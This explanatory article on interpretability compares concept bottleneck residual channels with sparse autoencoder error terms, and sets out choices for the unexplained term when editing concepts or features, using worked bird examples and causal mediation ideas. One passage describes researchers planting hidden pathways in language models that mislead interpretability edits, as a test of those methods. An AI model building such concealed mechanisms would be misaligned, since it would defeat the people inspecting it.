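# Holding unexplained terms fixed or recomputing them when intervening on concepts and dictionary features

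## Two kinds of model with a named part and an unnamed remainder

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through long lists of numbers that have no obvious meaning to a person. Interpretability research tries to attach meanings to them. Some engineers build a classifier that first predicts human concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then computes its answer from those. Other researchers train a separate tool to break a finished language model's internal activity into features, which people can then label. Both methods produce some named numbers, the explained part, and a person can change one to see what happens to the output. The names rarely cover everything that the rest of the computation uses. Whatever else it uses is the unexplained term, and anyone who edits the explained part must either leave this term alone or change it too.

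### Concept bottleneck models

Bird identification is the usual example of a concept bottleneck model. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) uses 11,788 photographs of 200 species and describes each bird by 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. An ordinary classifier predicts the species directly from pixels, while a concept bottleneck model takes two steps. A function g turns the photograph x into one score per attribute, and a second function f turns those scores into a species, so the prediction is f(g(x)). The 112 scores are the bottleneck because f receives no other information about the photograph. Training requires photographs labelled with both attributes and species, but the trained model needs only the photograph.

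This design is attractive because a person can correct the concept scores. If the model gives "black wing" a low score but a birdwatcher can see that the wing is black, she can overwrite the score with the right value and run f again on the corrected list. This is called a concept intervention. When Koh and colleagues simulated it by feeding in true attribute values, accuracy rose well past that of an ordinary network. Concept interventions can also answer what-if questions. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a black bird with a black beak, where changing the size from medium to large and keeping the other concepts fixed may change the predicted species from crow to raven.

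An edit of this kind changes a number inside the model but nothing in the outside world. Koh and colleagues point out that correcting a model's swelling score could improve its arthritis prediction even if causing a patient's knee to swell would never cause arthritis.

The bottleneck made these bird classifiers only slightly less accurate. The best version misclassified 19.9% of test photographs, compared with 17.5% for a standard network. But the attribute list was unusually good. Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to give every bird of a species the same attributes, and Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) found in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* that a simple linear classifier given the true attributes then identifies the species correctly every time.

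A concept set is incomplete when knowing the true value of every labelled concept still leaves some uncertainty about the label. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) write this as H(Y | C) > 0, where H(Y | C) is the entropy, or remaining uncertainty, of the label Y given the labelled concepts C. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026), concept sets are normally incomplete, because annotation is expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept a task will need. For instance, a model may have trouble recognising reptiles if "scales" is missing from the list.

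Marcou and colleagues cut the bird list from 112 attributes to 22 to measure the loss in accuracy. A strict bottleneck, which passes on only a yes or a no for each attribute, fell from 69.63% to 47.87% accuracy. An ordinary network got 64.77% on the same reduced benchmark. On a second dataset, with 50 classes of animal, cutting the concepts from 85 to 9 lowered the strict bottleneck's accuracy from 92.30% to 68.20%.

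Missing information explains only part of the drop in accuracy on birds. A linear classifier given the true values of the 22 attributes still gets 84.91% of the species right, a drop of about 15 points, while the model's accuracy fell by nearly 22. Misread attributes presumably account for much of the rest. With 22 attributes instead of 112, there is much less other evidence to offset a mistake about the beak.

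### The residual channel and leakage

To fix this, designers let more information through by giving f extra unlabelled numbers, also computed from the photograph. These numbers form a residual channel. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, prefer the term "sidechannel" and note that "sidepath" is also used. A hybrid bottleneck places the unlabelled numbers beside the concept scores, while a concept embedding model puts them inside the concepts by making each concept a vector instead of a single score.

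Adding an unnamed remainder works, at least for accuracy. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) took a network that sorted images into 100 classes with 70.1% accuracy and replaced its last step with a predictor based on 170 visual concepts, which lowered accuracy to 52.0%. They then froze that predictor and trained a second one, with access to the network's full internal representation, to make up for what the concepts missed. Together they reached 68.0%. On the birds with 22 attributes, Marcou and colleagues got 64.77% from a concept embedding model, level with the ordinary network.

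With the channel added, the concepts alone no longer determine the answer. Debot and Marra describe the extreme case, in which the channel encodes the class label directly and f can predict the label without using the concepts. Koh and colleagues had earlier objected that a side channel from input to label makes it impossible to intervene on one concept in isolation. The birdwatcher can correct the wing colour, but any information about the wing that the channel extracted from the photograph still reaches f.

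A concept representation or a residual channel can also carry information beyond what the concept's true label carries, which is called leakage. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated it with handwritten digits. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones. The only two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five", and the researchers removed every four and every five from the data, so both concepts were false for every image. A classifier built on the true concept labels should therefore score 50%. The researchers first trained the concept predictor without using the odd or even labels, then trained a second network to predict those labels from the two concept scores alone. The second network reached 69% accuracy.

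The explanation is that the scores are probabilities. Scores of 0.02 and 0.2 both mean "not a four", but the image that scored 0.2 probably looks more like a four, and a network can use that difference, which a yes-or-no label would not record.

Mahinpei and colleagues tested whether a spare unlabelled dimension would absorb extra information and leave the concept scores clean, using an artificial task with three independent concepts, one of them without labels. The spare dimension did not reliably line up with the missing concept, and sometimes it carried information about the two labelled ones. The division between named and unnamed parts therefore describes how the designer labelled the numbers, but is a much weaker guide to what they contain. Editing a concept score can erase leaked information that f was using, and an untouched residual channel can still carry the value that the edit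 was supposed to correct. Whether this does harm is disputed. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that models with incomplete concepts need some leakage to be accurate, and that it can be benign.

### Transformers and sparse autoencoders

Language models differ in that nobody chose their concepts in advance. Most are transformers, which process text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers. For each token, the model maintains a running vector called the residual stream, which is unrelated to the residual channel despite the similar name. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer has an attention component, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at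 each token. Both take the stream as input and add their output back to it, so everything the layers pass to one another goes through the stream, whether or not anyone can interpret it.

Single neurons make poor units of explanation because one neuron tends to respond to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network trained to find better units. It takes an activation vector x from one place in the language model, often the residual stream at a particular layer. Its encoder turns x into a long list of feature activations by multiplying it by a matrix, adding a constant vector and applying a function that leaves only a few entries non-zero. Its decoder has a fixed direction for each feature. It scales each direction by the feature's activation, then adds the results and another constant vector to give a reconstruction x̂. Training favours a small distance between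 x and x̂ and penalises or limits the number of active features.

The list of features, or dictionary, is usually much longer than the vector it describes. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) used dictionaries 64 times as long as the activation vectors for one small model and 8 times as long for a larger one. Templeton (2026) describes dictionaries of up to 34 million features for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's 2024 model.

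People label dictionary features after the features are learned, by looking at the texts on which each one is most active and trying to find a pattern, such as Polish surnames. Sometimes there is no pattern, so a dictionary feature is not guaranteed to have a meaning the way a supervised bird attribute is supposed to be.

The reconstruction is never perfect, and the error term is the gap: ε(x) = x − x̂. Rearranged, this gives the identity on which dictionary methods rest:

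x = x̂ + ε(x), or activation = reconstruction + error term.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) studies this difference. The identity holds by definition for any dictionary, even one that always outputs zero and leaves the whole activation in the error term. It guarantees only that adding the error back restores the original activation exactly. How much performance depends on the error has to be measured, and it can depend on it heavily. When Marks and colleagues removed the residual stream error terms from the circuits they were testing, performance collapsed, while removing the error terms of the attention and MLP components did less damage.

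A transcoder has the same encoder-decoder structure, but it takes a component's input and predicts that component's output. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) explains this for MLPs. The error term is the component's true output minus the predicted one. To trace a computation across layers, analysts can substitute transcoders for the MLPs and study the resulting replacement model alongside the original.

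### Editing a feature, and what is left over

Edits to dictionary features go by several names. Ablation removes a feature's contribution on a given input by setting its activation to zero or to its average over a dataset. Marks and colleagues used it to repair a profession classifier trained on data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. A person picked out the gender-related features, and ablating them made the classifier generalise better. Clamping sets a feature to a chosen value whatever the input. Steering is an edit meant to change the model's behaviour in a particular way, usually by clamping a feature high or low or by adding a multiple of its direction to the model's activation vector.

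Templeton reports that features can steer Claude 3 Sonnet in ways that fit their labels, but the strength of the steering matters. When Anthropic tested 29 features related to social biases and political ideologies, the same moderate range of steering strengths left the model's general ability largely intact for all 29.

Analysts often work only with the change an edit makes. For transcoders, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) subtracts the original feature activations from the edited ones, passes the difference through the decoder and adds the result to the MLP's output.

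When the birdwatcher corrects a wing colour, she has a true value to aim for, and the obvious test is whether the species prediction improves. An edit to a dictionary feature has no such target, since no label gives the right activation for a Polish-surname feature in the middle of a sentence. An analyst who doubles that activation is asking what the network would do in a state it might never reach by itself.

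The unexplained terms are similar in form. Each is an unlabeled vector that later computation uses together with the explained part. Espinosa Zarlenga compares the two fields on this basis, treating steering with clean dictionary features as a case of benign leakage. The main difference between the two settings is where the terms come from. Training shaped the residual channel to help with the task. It is part of the deployed model, f depends on it, and a designer who dislikes how it behaves under edits can retrain the model with a different objective.

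The error term is the part of the activation x that an analyst's dictionary fails to reconstruct. The network learned its weights without the dictionary, and training the dictionary does not change them. When the deployed network runs, it computes with all of x and does not split it into a reconstruction and an error. A better dictionary would shrink the error without changing the network.

In both settings, editing the named part leaves a remainder that no longer matches it. The birdwatcher's residual channel may still hold traces of a brown wing after she has set the wing to black. The analyst's error term was computed for the activation as it was before the feature was set to zero. Someone, or a default in the code, must then determine whether the remainder is kept, removed, adjusted by a rule, or recomputed from the edited state.

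## Stating the intervention: what changes, what stays, and what the result is about

The model's output is F(s, u), where s is the explained part, u is the unexplained term, and F is all the computation that comes after them. In a hybrid concept bottleneck model, s is the list of concept scores, u is the residual channel, and F is the label predictor. With a sparse autoencoder at one layer of a language model, s is the list of feature activations and u is the error term. F decodes s, adds u, and runs the remaining layers on the sum.

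An edit changes s to s′. The output then depends on both s′ and the value of u used with it, so "we set the wing to black" doesn't fully describe the experiment.

A toy model shows how much the other half can matter. It detects cormorants, which are black seabirds, from one concept score c for "black wing" and one unlabelled residual number z. Its output is 0.4c + 0.6z, and it classifies a photograph as "cormorant" if the output is at least 0.75. For one photograph the encoder gives c = 0.2 and z = 0.3, so the output is 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.26. A birdwatcher sees that the wing is black and sets c to 1.

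### Four choices for the unexplained term

If she holds z fixed at 0.3, the output rises to 0.4 + 0.18 = 0.58, which is still below the threshold. Marcou and colleagues point out that most residual concept models hold the residual fixed in this way, and Verghese and colleagues make the same assumption when they define a harmful intervention.

In a dictionary method, an analyst can hold the error term fixed without computing it. If the reconstruction is Ws + b, the original activation is x = Ws + b + ε, where ε is the error. Replacing s with s′ and keeping ε gives Ws′ + b + ε, which equals x + W(s′ − s), so the analyst can decode only the change in s and add it to x. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) edits features of an image model this way. It multiplies one feature's activation by a factor γ and moves the activation vector along that feature's decoder direction, so γ = 1 leaves the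 vector unchanged.

Dropping the unexplained term means setting u to zero, which gives an edited output of 0.40 in the toy model. But dropping z also lowers the unedited output, from 0.26 to 0.08. The difference between 0.40 and the original 0.26 is a rise of 0.14, which combines a rise of 0.32 from the edit with a fall of 0.18 from losing z. The right baseline is therefore F(s, 0), which is 0.08. *From Activation to Intervention* rejects decoding the edited features directly because doing so mixes the reconstruction error with the edit.

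The loss can be large in a language model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025) replaced every MLP's output in an 18-layer model with the output of transcoders, without adding the errors back. With their largest dictionary and no features edited, the modified model's most likely next token matched the original's on about half of a varied set of test prompts.

Updating by a rule sets u to a value that depends on the edit. Suppose the rule raises z by 0.75 for each unit of c. The score c went up by 0.8, so z rises by 0.6, reaching 0.9, and the output becomes 0.4 + 0.54 = 0.94. The model now answers "cormorant". A designer can pick the rule by hand or fit it to data. Marcou and colleagues fit theirs using Gaussian conditioning, which shifts z according to its learned covariance with the concepts.

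Recomputing means rerunning whatever produces u on the edited state, and the result depends on the model's architecture. In an ordinary hybrid model, the encoder computes both c and z from the photograph, and neither feeds into the other. Rerunning it on the same photograph still gives z = 0.3, so recomputing has no effect unless the photograph also changes. In a language model, by contrast, an edit at layer 10 changes the input to layer 11, so the error terms change from layer 11 onward. An analyst can also re-encode the edited vector at layer 10, which may give a new error there.

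| Choice | z after the edit | Output with c = 0.2 | Output with c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fixed | 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Drop | 0 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Update by a rule (0.75 per unit of c) | 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| Recompute from the same photograph | 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

### The gap between the answers

Let u′ be the unexplained term after it has responded to the edit. The full change in the output splits into two parts:

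F(s′, u′) − F(s, u) = [F(s′, u) − F(s, u)] + [F(s′, u′) − F(s′, u)].

An experiment that holds u fixed measures the first bracket. The second bracket is the difference between that result and the result when u can change. With the 0.75 rule, the total change of 0.68 splits into 0.32 and 0.36, so holding z fixed leaves out more than half of it.

The gap is zero if u does not respond to the edit, so that u′ = u, or if its response does not affect the output of F. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call the set of changes that leave the output alone the behavioural null-space. They define it relative to a particular set of states, which matters here because the change in u must have no effect on the output when s′ is in place. For example, if the output were c times z, changing z would have no effect at c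 = 0 but would change the output at c = 1.

For small changes in u, the gap is roughly the slope of F with respect to u multiplied by u′ − u. The gap therefore depends on how sensitive later layers are to the change in the error term, so a small error term can matter more than a big one. A test that records only the final answer can miss the gap. If z had risen only to 0.5, for example, the output would have been 0.70 and the model would still have rejected the bird. Averaging over many inputs can also hide gaps, because gaps of opposite sign can cancel.

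### Three questions an edit might answer

The correct choice of u depends on what the result is supposed to be about, and there are three common possibilities.

The insertion question is what this network does when someone inserts the edited vector. Holding u fixed answers it exactly, provided the claim is about inserting s′ together with the old u. The birdwatcher's model does output 0.58 for that input. For dictionary features, Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, write the result of an edit that keeps the error term as F(H + Δ), where H is the original activation, Δ is the change, and F is the real network from that layer onwards. The answer is right even if the feature has a misleading label or the dictionary is bad, because we run the network on a definite vector and observe its output.

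Researchers still have to run the edit to learn its effect. Guo and colleagues prove that statistics from ordinary runs, such as the correlation between a feature and an answer, do not in general determine the size or even the sign of that effect. Two networks can match on every activation that ordinary prompts produce and still differ when an edit moves an activation in a direction in which those prompts never move it.

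In one example, Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with probability 0.349. Removing the feature that a statistical method ranked first barely changed this probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the edit was only a quarter as large. Across four pairs of models and dictionaries, predictions from the network's gradient got the direction of the effect right for 91–97% of single-feature ablations that had any effect. Predictions from a linear fit to observed activations were right for only 17–35%, which is worse than random guessing, presumably in part because the fit used only the last token and so predicted no change for features active elsewhere.

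The surrogate question is what the original network would do, given an edit the analyst made in a copy. Ameisen and colleagues build such a copy, the local replacement model, for one prompt at a time. It replaces the MLPs with transcoders and adds the stored errors back as constants, so it matches the original exactly until someone edits it.

A single MLP shows where it can go wrong. Call the MLP M and its transcoder T, and let v₀ be the MLP's input on the original prompt. The stored error is M(v₀) − T(v₀). After an edit in an earlier layer the input becomes v₁. The real MLP now outputs M(v₁), but the copy outputs T(v₁) plus the stored error, so the copy is off by

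[M(v₁) − T(v₁)] − [M(v₀) − T(v₀)].

The copy leaves out any change in the error, which is the error on the edited input minus the error on the original one. It is right at this step only if the error does not respond to the edit. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. Their copy also freezes the attention patterns, which set how much each token draws on the others, and the factors the network uses to rescale its vectors. Both can change in response to an edit.

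The surrogate question comes up less often with concept models, but it applies to the post-hoc bottleneck of Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou. Editing a concept in that bottleneck shows what the rebuilt classifier does. The rebuilt classifier is slightly less accurate than the original network, so the two are not the same classifier.

The changed-input question is what would have happened on an input where the concept was actually different, such as a photograph in which the wing looked clearly black. z would then come from that photograph, so holding it at 0.3 is right only if that photograph would also have given 0.3.

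There is a geometric reason to doubt that in general. Suppose the pairs (s, u) that arise on real inputs fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Combining s from the rightmost point, (r, 0), with u from the top point, (0, r), gives (r, r). This pair is r√2 from the centre, outside the disc, so no real input produces it. Grant and colleagues prove more generally that mixing coordinates eventually produces a point outside the region unless the region is a box with sides parallel to the axes. In such a box, any value of s can occur with any value of u. In any other region, s and u constrain each other, and an edit that changes s while holding u fixed ignores the constraint.

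An edit that moves activations outside their natural region can be harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate parts of the network that ordinary inputs never use. To test this, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted extra pathways in four language models. The pathways did nothing on any of the benchmark prompts but switched on when an edit pushed later layers out of their usual range, so they knew which edits relied on the pathways. For a task that required choosing between "he" and "she", they used a method that trains a direction in the activations until swapping its value between two prompts swaps the pronoun. When the planted pathways worked by driving individual units out of their usual range, they accounted for most of the decision in 81–100% of the method's successes.

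All of those successes answer the insertion question correctly, but most are wrong as accounts of how the model picks a pronoun in ordinary text. It is less clear how often this happens without planted pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on individual units outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% in one setting, a subject–verb agreement task where the method could not use the direction that carried the genuine signal. Liu and Chen's check is also unreliable for pathways in which each unit stays within its usual range and only the combination is unusual.

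Researchers can easily run an experiment that answers one of these questions and report it as an answer to another. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, read 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be taken as stronger than their evidence supports. They attribute this more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings, and they want researchers to state the exact quantity they want to measure and the kind of edit that would measure it.

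### Direct and total effects

Statisticians know this problem from medicine. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, discusses a drug that causes headaches as a side effect. Patients with headaches take aspirin, and the aspirin may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. So there are several ways to ask what the drug does:

- The total effect compares treated with untreated patients and lets everyone take whatever aspirin they end up taking.
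- The controlled direct effect compares them while everyone takes the same prescribed dose of aspirin.
- The natural direct effect gives each patient the drug but keeps their aspirin at the level they would have taken without it.

The drug corresponds to the edit from s to s′, and the aspirin corresponds to u. Holding u fixed measures a natural direct effect, because each input keeps its original value of u. Dropping u measures a controlled direct effect, because it sets u to zero for every input, like prescribing no aspirin to anyone. Measuring a total effect requires u′, the value u would actually have taken after the edit.

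The gap, F(s′, u′) − F(s′, u), also has a name in this literature, the "total indirect effect". According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Robins and Greenland had already split the total effect in 1992 into this effect and a "pure direct effect", which Pearl calls natural.

Changing only u while leaving s alone gives F(s, u′) − F(s, u), which Pearl calls the natural indirect effect. This equals the gap in the cormorant model, where both are 0.36, because the output is a plain sum. It fails to measure the gap when s and u interact. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. If aspirin alone also does nothing for this patient, then neither the drug nor the aspirin has an effect by itself, but treating the patient cures them because they take both. Similarly, an analyst who sees no effect from editing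 a feature with the error held fixed, and none from changing the error alone, cannot conclude that changing both would do nothing.

The two parts can also have opposite signs. In another of Pearl's examples, doctors suspect a contraceptive pill of causing blood clots, but the pill also prevents pregnancies, which themselves make clots more likely. The total effect could be small or even favourable while the direct effect is harmful. Pearl argues that the direct effect is more useful here because it reflects a stable biological relationship and does not depend on how likely the women in a given population are to become pregnant. A similar argument supports holding z fixed when the aim is to learn how the label predictor itself uses a concept, since that use does not depend on which concepts and backgrounds happened to appear together in one set of photographs.

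The natural direct effect is harder to get than the total effect in medicine, but easier in a network. A randomised trial gives the total effect, but the natural direct effect requires treating a patient while giving them the amount of aspirin they would have taken without the treatment. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (2019) calls this a world of the imagination that nobody can observe. The equivalent is routine in a network, where the analyst runs the input once, stores u, and inserts it in a second run.

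The total effect is easy to compute in a network only if s influences u within the network. When an edit at layer 10 changes the errors at later layers, running the original layers forward computes those changes. In a hybrid concept model, c does not influence z inside the network. Any connection between them comes from the photograph and the bird, so we can't use the model to compute how z would have changed.

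### What a correlation leaves open

The obvious substitute is to look at how c and z vary together in the training data. Suppose z is on average 0.75 higher in photographs of black-winged birds than in others. The 0.75 rule could have come from this difference, which could have arisen in at least two ways.

In one case, z picks up dark feathers on the same wing, so it partly measures the same concept. Glare washed out the wing in this photograph, which lowered both z and the concept's value. In a clear photograph, z would have been about 0.9. Raising z therefore answers the changed-input question correctly, and the held-fixed output of 0.58 is wrong.

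In the other case, z detects the sea. Most of the black-winged birds in the training set were cormorants on the coast, so a high z usually came with a high c. But this photograph shows a blackbird in a garden. Its wing is black, so the birdwatcher is right to correct c. The encoder was also right to give z a low value, because there is no sea. A clearer photograph of the same bird in the same garden would still give z = 0.3. Holding z fixed gives an output of 0.58, and the model correctly rejects the bird. The rule wrongly raises z to 0.9, which gives an output of 0.94, and the model misclassifies the blackbird as a cormorant.

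Both stories fit the same correlation. Joshi and colleagues note that if A correlates with B, A may cause B, or something else may cause both. They add that a claim about what would have happened on a particular input needs a causal model that specifies what stays the same. In the garden, the background stays the same when the wing changes, but we can't infer that from the slope of 0.75.

Pearl shows that if nothing else influences both the concept and z, the observed frequencies of z for each value of the concept can stand in for the effect of changing the concept. If something such as habitat influences both, the comparison has to be made within each habitat. Among garden photographs alone, z would not rise with wing colour, so the rule would leave z unchanged. But this requires someone to have recorded habitat and thought of every other common cause. Marcou and colleagues' conditioning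 uses statistical dependence, and they contrast it with causal concept graph models, which specify which concept influences which. A causal graph helps only if its arrows are right, and it would also have to include z, which nobody has labelled.

An experiment can avoid much of this. For a network, F is known exactly, and only z's response is unknown. Someone could retouch the garden photograph so that the wing is plainly black, leave the rest of the picture alone, and run the encoder again. If z stays near 0.3, holding it fixed was right for this bird, and if it rises to 0.9, using the rule was right. The main worry is that the encoder may respond to traces left by the retouching.

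## Correcting a concept while the residual channel keeps its old value

People correcting a concept usually overwrite its score, leave the residual channel unchanged and read off the new answer, rather than editing the image each time. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) makes this an explicit design rule. How much the old residual value matters depends on where the channel joins the computation.

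### The edit in three designs

In a hybrid bottleneck, the label predictor f takes the concept scores c and the residual numbers z side by side, written [c, z]. Correcting concept i replaces c_i with the true value c_i′ and leaves every other number alone. If f is linear, it gives each species a score, and the correction changes that score by

w_i (c_i′ − c_i),

where w_i is the weight that the species puts on concept i. The residual channel does not appear in this expression, but it did affect w_i, because training fitted the weights on c and z together. If z already contains the wing colour, training can reach a low error with a small w_i.

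The birdwatcher also needs a number to write in. Many label predictors take logits, unbounded numbers that a sigmoid function converts into probabilities between 0 and 1. A probability of exactly 1 would need an infinite logit, so for their bird models, Koh and colleagues set each concept to the 95th percentile of its logits in the training data if the attribute was present, and to the 5th percentile if it was absent.

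In the post-hoc hybrid of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, the concept scores come from projecting the original network's internal vector h onto one direction per concept. A sparse linear predictor g turns them into class scores, and the second predictor, r, is a linear function of h itself. The output is the sum

g(c) + r(h),

so editing c changes only the first term. The change is again w_i (c_i′ − c_i), but here training settled w_i before r existed, so r could not make it smaller. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) tested this on datasets where the plain post-hoc bottleneck had responded poorly to corrections. Adding r improved average performance slightly and had no significant effect on how steeply performance rose as more concepts were right.

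The residual channel r takes all of h as input, including the part used to compute the wing score. Suppose "cormorant" trails "gull" by 2 points, and 1 of those points comes from r's response to a brown wing. Correcting the wing score narrows the gap by 1.5 points. That would be enough to change the answer to "cormorant" if r's response to the brown wing were also removed, but r(h) keeps its old value, so the answer is still "gull".

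A concept embedding model has no separate channel. For each concept, the encoder computes two vectors from the photograph: c⁺, meant for when the concept is present, and c⁻, for when it is absent. A small scoring function takes both vectors and gives the probability p that the concept is present. The label predictor receives the mixture

p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻.

In the bird model of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, each vector has 16 numbers, so 112 concepts become a bottleneck of 1,792 numbers. To correct a concept, the birdwatcher sets p to 1 or 0, and both vectors keep the values that the encoder gave them. If p was 0.1 and she sets it to 1, f used to receive 10% of c⁺ and 90% of c⁻, and now it receives c⁺ alone. With a linear f, a species score changes by

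(p′ − p) w · (c⁺ − c⁻),

where w is now a list of 16 weights.

In a linear hybrid model, a given change in the wing score moves the cormorant score by the same amount in every photograph. In an embedding model, the amount varies because c⁺ and c⁻ differ between photographs. Suppose that in one photograph, at full weight, c⁺ contributes 2 points to the cormorant score and c⁻ contributes −1. Raising p from 0.1 to 1 then raises their combined contribution from −0.7 to 2. In another photograph, the two vectors contribute 0.3 and 0.5 at full weight, and the same correction lowers the combined contribution from 0.48 to 0.3.

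If p is the explained part and the two vectors are the unexplained term, the edit holds the unexplained term fixed. But p also controls how much of each vector the model uses. Each vector can carry unlabelled information about the photograph, so changing the wing colour in this design by switching from c⁻ to c⁺ always replaces one set of unlabelled information with another.

### How a correction can have no effect

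Suppose one of the unlabelled numbers in a hybrid model always equals the wing score. A linear f could put all its weight on the score, all of it on the unlabelled copy, or some on each. These versions of f give identical answers for every unedited photograph, so accuracy on the label cannot distinguish them. But correcting the score while the copy keeps its old value has its full effect in the first version and none in the second.

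Training usually includes a mild penalty on squared weights, which favours spreading the weight evenly across copies of the same score. With d exact copies in the residual channel, the correction keeps 1/(d + 1) of its full effect, so nine copies would leave a tenth. The channel has plenty of room for copies. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, for example, gave their hybrid bird model 1,680 unlabelled numbers alongside its 112 concept scores to match the size of their embedding model.

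A correction can also fail when z holds no copy of any concept. Debot and Marra consider a label that is the XOR of two concepts, meaning it is true when exactly one of them is true. The two concepts determine the label completely, but no linear function of them can compute it, so a linear f needs the residual channel to supply the answer. Suppose the birdwatcher changes the first concept from false to true. The label score should go up if the second concept is false and down if it is true. A linear f adds the same w₁ in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one of them, and z still supplies the XOR computed from the encoder's original input.

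An embedding model can do better here. Suppose the first concept's c⁺ contributes 1 when the second concept is false and 0 when it is true, and c⁻ does the reverse. Correcting the first concept then gives the right answer in every case. However, the first concept's vectors now contain the encoder's estimate of the second concept. If that estimate is wrong and f relies on these vectors, correcting the second concept has no effect, because the wrong value remains in the first concept's vectors.

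### What happened when researchers corrected concepts

The earliest of these tests used bottlenecks with no residual channel. Koh and colleagues had a model grade arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs. Correcting just two concepts cut the root mean square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But replacing concept scores with their true values slightly increased the error of a control model. Koh and colleagues had trained this model to minimise the label error plus λ times the concept error, with λ set to only 0.01, so label accuracy dominated.

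Corrections also helped on the birds, although a large gain required correcting several groups of attributes. The jointly trained bird model, which had the best accuracy without corrections, was again an exception. Koh and colleagues suspected that the percentile trick was the cause, so they trained a version in which f took probabilities instead of logits. Corrections helped this version, but the error without corrections rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

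Models whose two halves were trained separately responded best to correction on both tasks. In those models, f learned from true concept values, which are what a correction inserts. When f learns from the encoder's scores, it can come to depend on other information in those scores, which a correction removes.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues then compared plain, hybrid and embedding models of the same capacity. They used the birds with all 112 attributes and a set of celebrity faces with deliberately incomplete concepts. Eight facial attributes defined 256 classes of face, but the models received labels for only six of the attributes. The researchers also included an XOR task. They trained each model five times and used a single linear layer as the label predictor. Accuracy before any correction was as follows:

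| Model | XOR | Birds | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| No concept training | 99.3% | 73.4% | 26.8% |
| Plain bottleneck, yes-or-no scores | 51.3% | 67.1% | 24.2% |
| Plain bottleneck, probabilities | 51.4% | 73.0% | 25.1% |
| Hybrid bottleneck | 99.2% | 70.7% | 30.2% |
| Embedding model | 99.2% | 77.1% | 30.6% |

The concept-based models predicted the concepts about equally well, so concept accuracy alone gave little reason to prefer one. They differed when the researchers corrected randomly chosen concepts. These corrections barely changed the hybrid model's accuracy, and after several of them it was less accurate than even the plain bottlenecks. Feeding the hybrid model logits instead of probabilities made no difference. The embedding model improved strongly with more corrections.

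The researchers also put in wrong values on purpose, which hardly affected the hybrid model but quickly made the plain bottlenecks worse. The embedding model withstood a few wrong values, then deteriorated too. A model that responds to neither right nor wrong values is probably getting its answer from somewhere other than the concepts. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) uses the same pair of tests to look for this bypassing, but treats the result only as a measure of responsiveness, since an unresponsive model could have other faults. On the birds, it found that an embedding model gained less from true concepts than a plain bottleneck did.

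That last result fits part of the original comparison. Plain bottlenecks with separately trained halves tended to respond better to correct values than the embedding model did on the birds, where the concepts are complete, but the embedding model did much better than they did on the faces, where two attributes are missing.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues edited weights instead of scores in the post-hoc hybrid. They trained classifiers on photographs with a misleading pattern, such as a dog near every table, and tested them on tables without dogs. To repair a classifier, they set the weight from "dog" to "table" to zero and scaled up the remaining weights. Over ten such scenarios, the edit raised accuracy on the affected class from 65.6% to 75.0% without r, but only from 65.7% to 71.3% with it. The researchers attribute the smaller gain to information about the dog that remains in r.

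The difference is not large relative to the standard errors of those final accuracies, which are 1.9 points without r and 2.7 with it. It also nearly vanished in a second experiment, in which 30 volunteers chose which concepts to remove from models with a different set of concepts. The gain there averaged 9.9 points without r and 9.4 with it. So a residual that still encodes the dog can weaken an edit, but how much depends on the concepts and on what missing information r had to supply.

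### Practising corrections during training

Much of the embedding model's response came from a training method called RandInt, short for random interventions. At each training step, RandInt replaces each concept's predicted p with the true value, independently and with probability 0.25. After training, the model uses its own predictions when it runs normally.

Suppose the model predicts p = 0.1 for a photograph of a black-winged bird. The mixture contains only a tenth of c⁺, so the label error has only a tenth of its usual influence on that vector. Training therefore barely shapes c⁺ for this photograph, even though a correction would switch to c⁺. RandInt helps because it sometimes sets p to 1, so that the label error acts on c⁺ alone.

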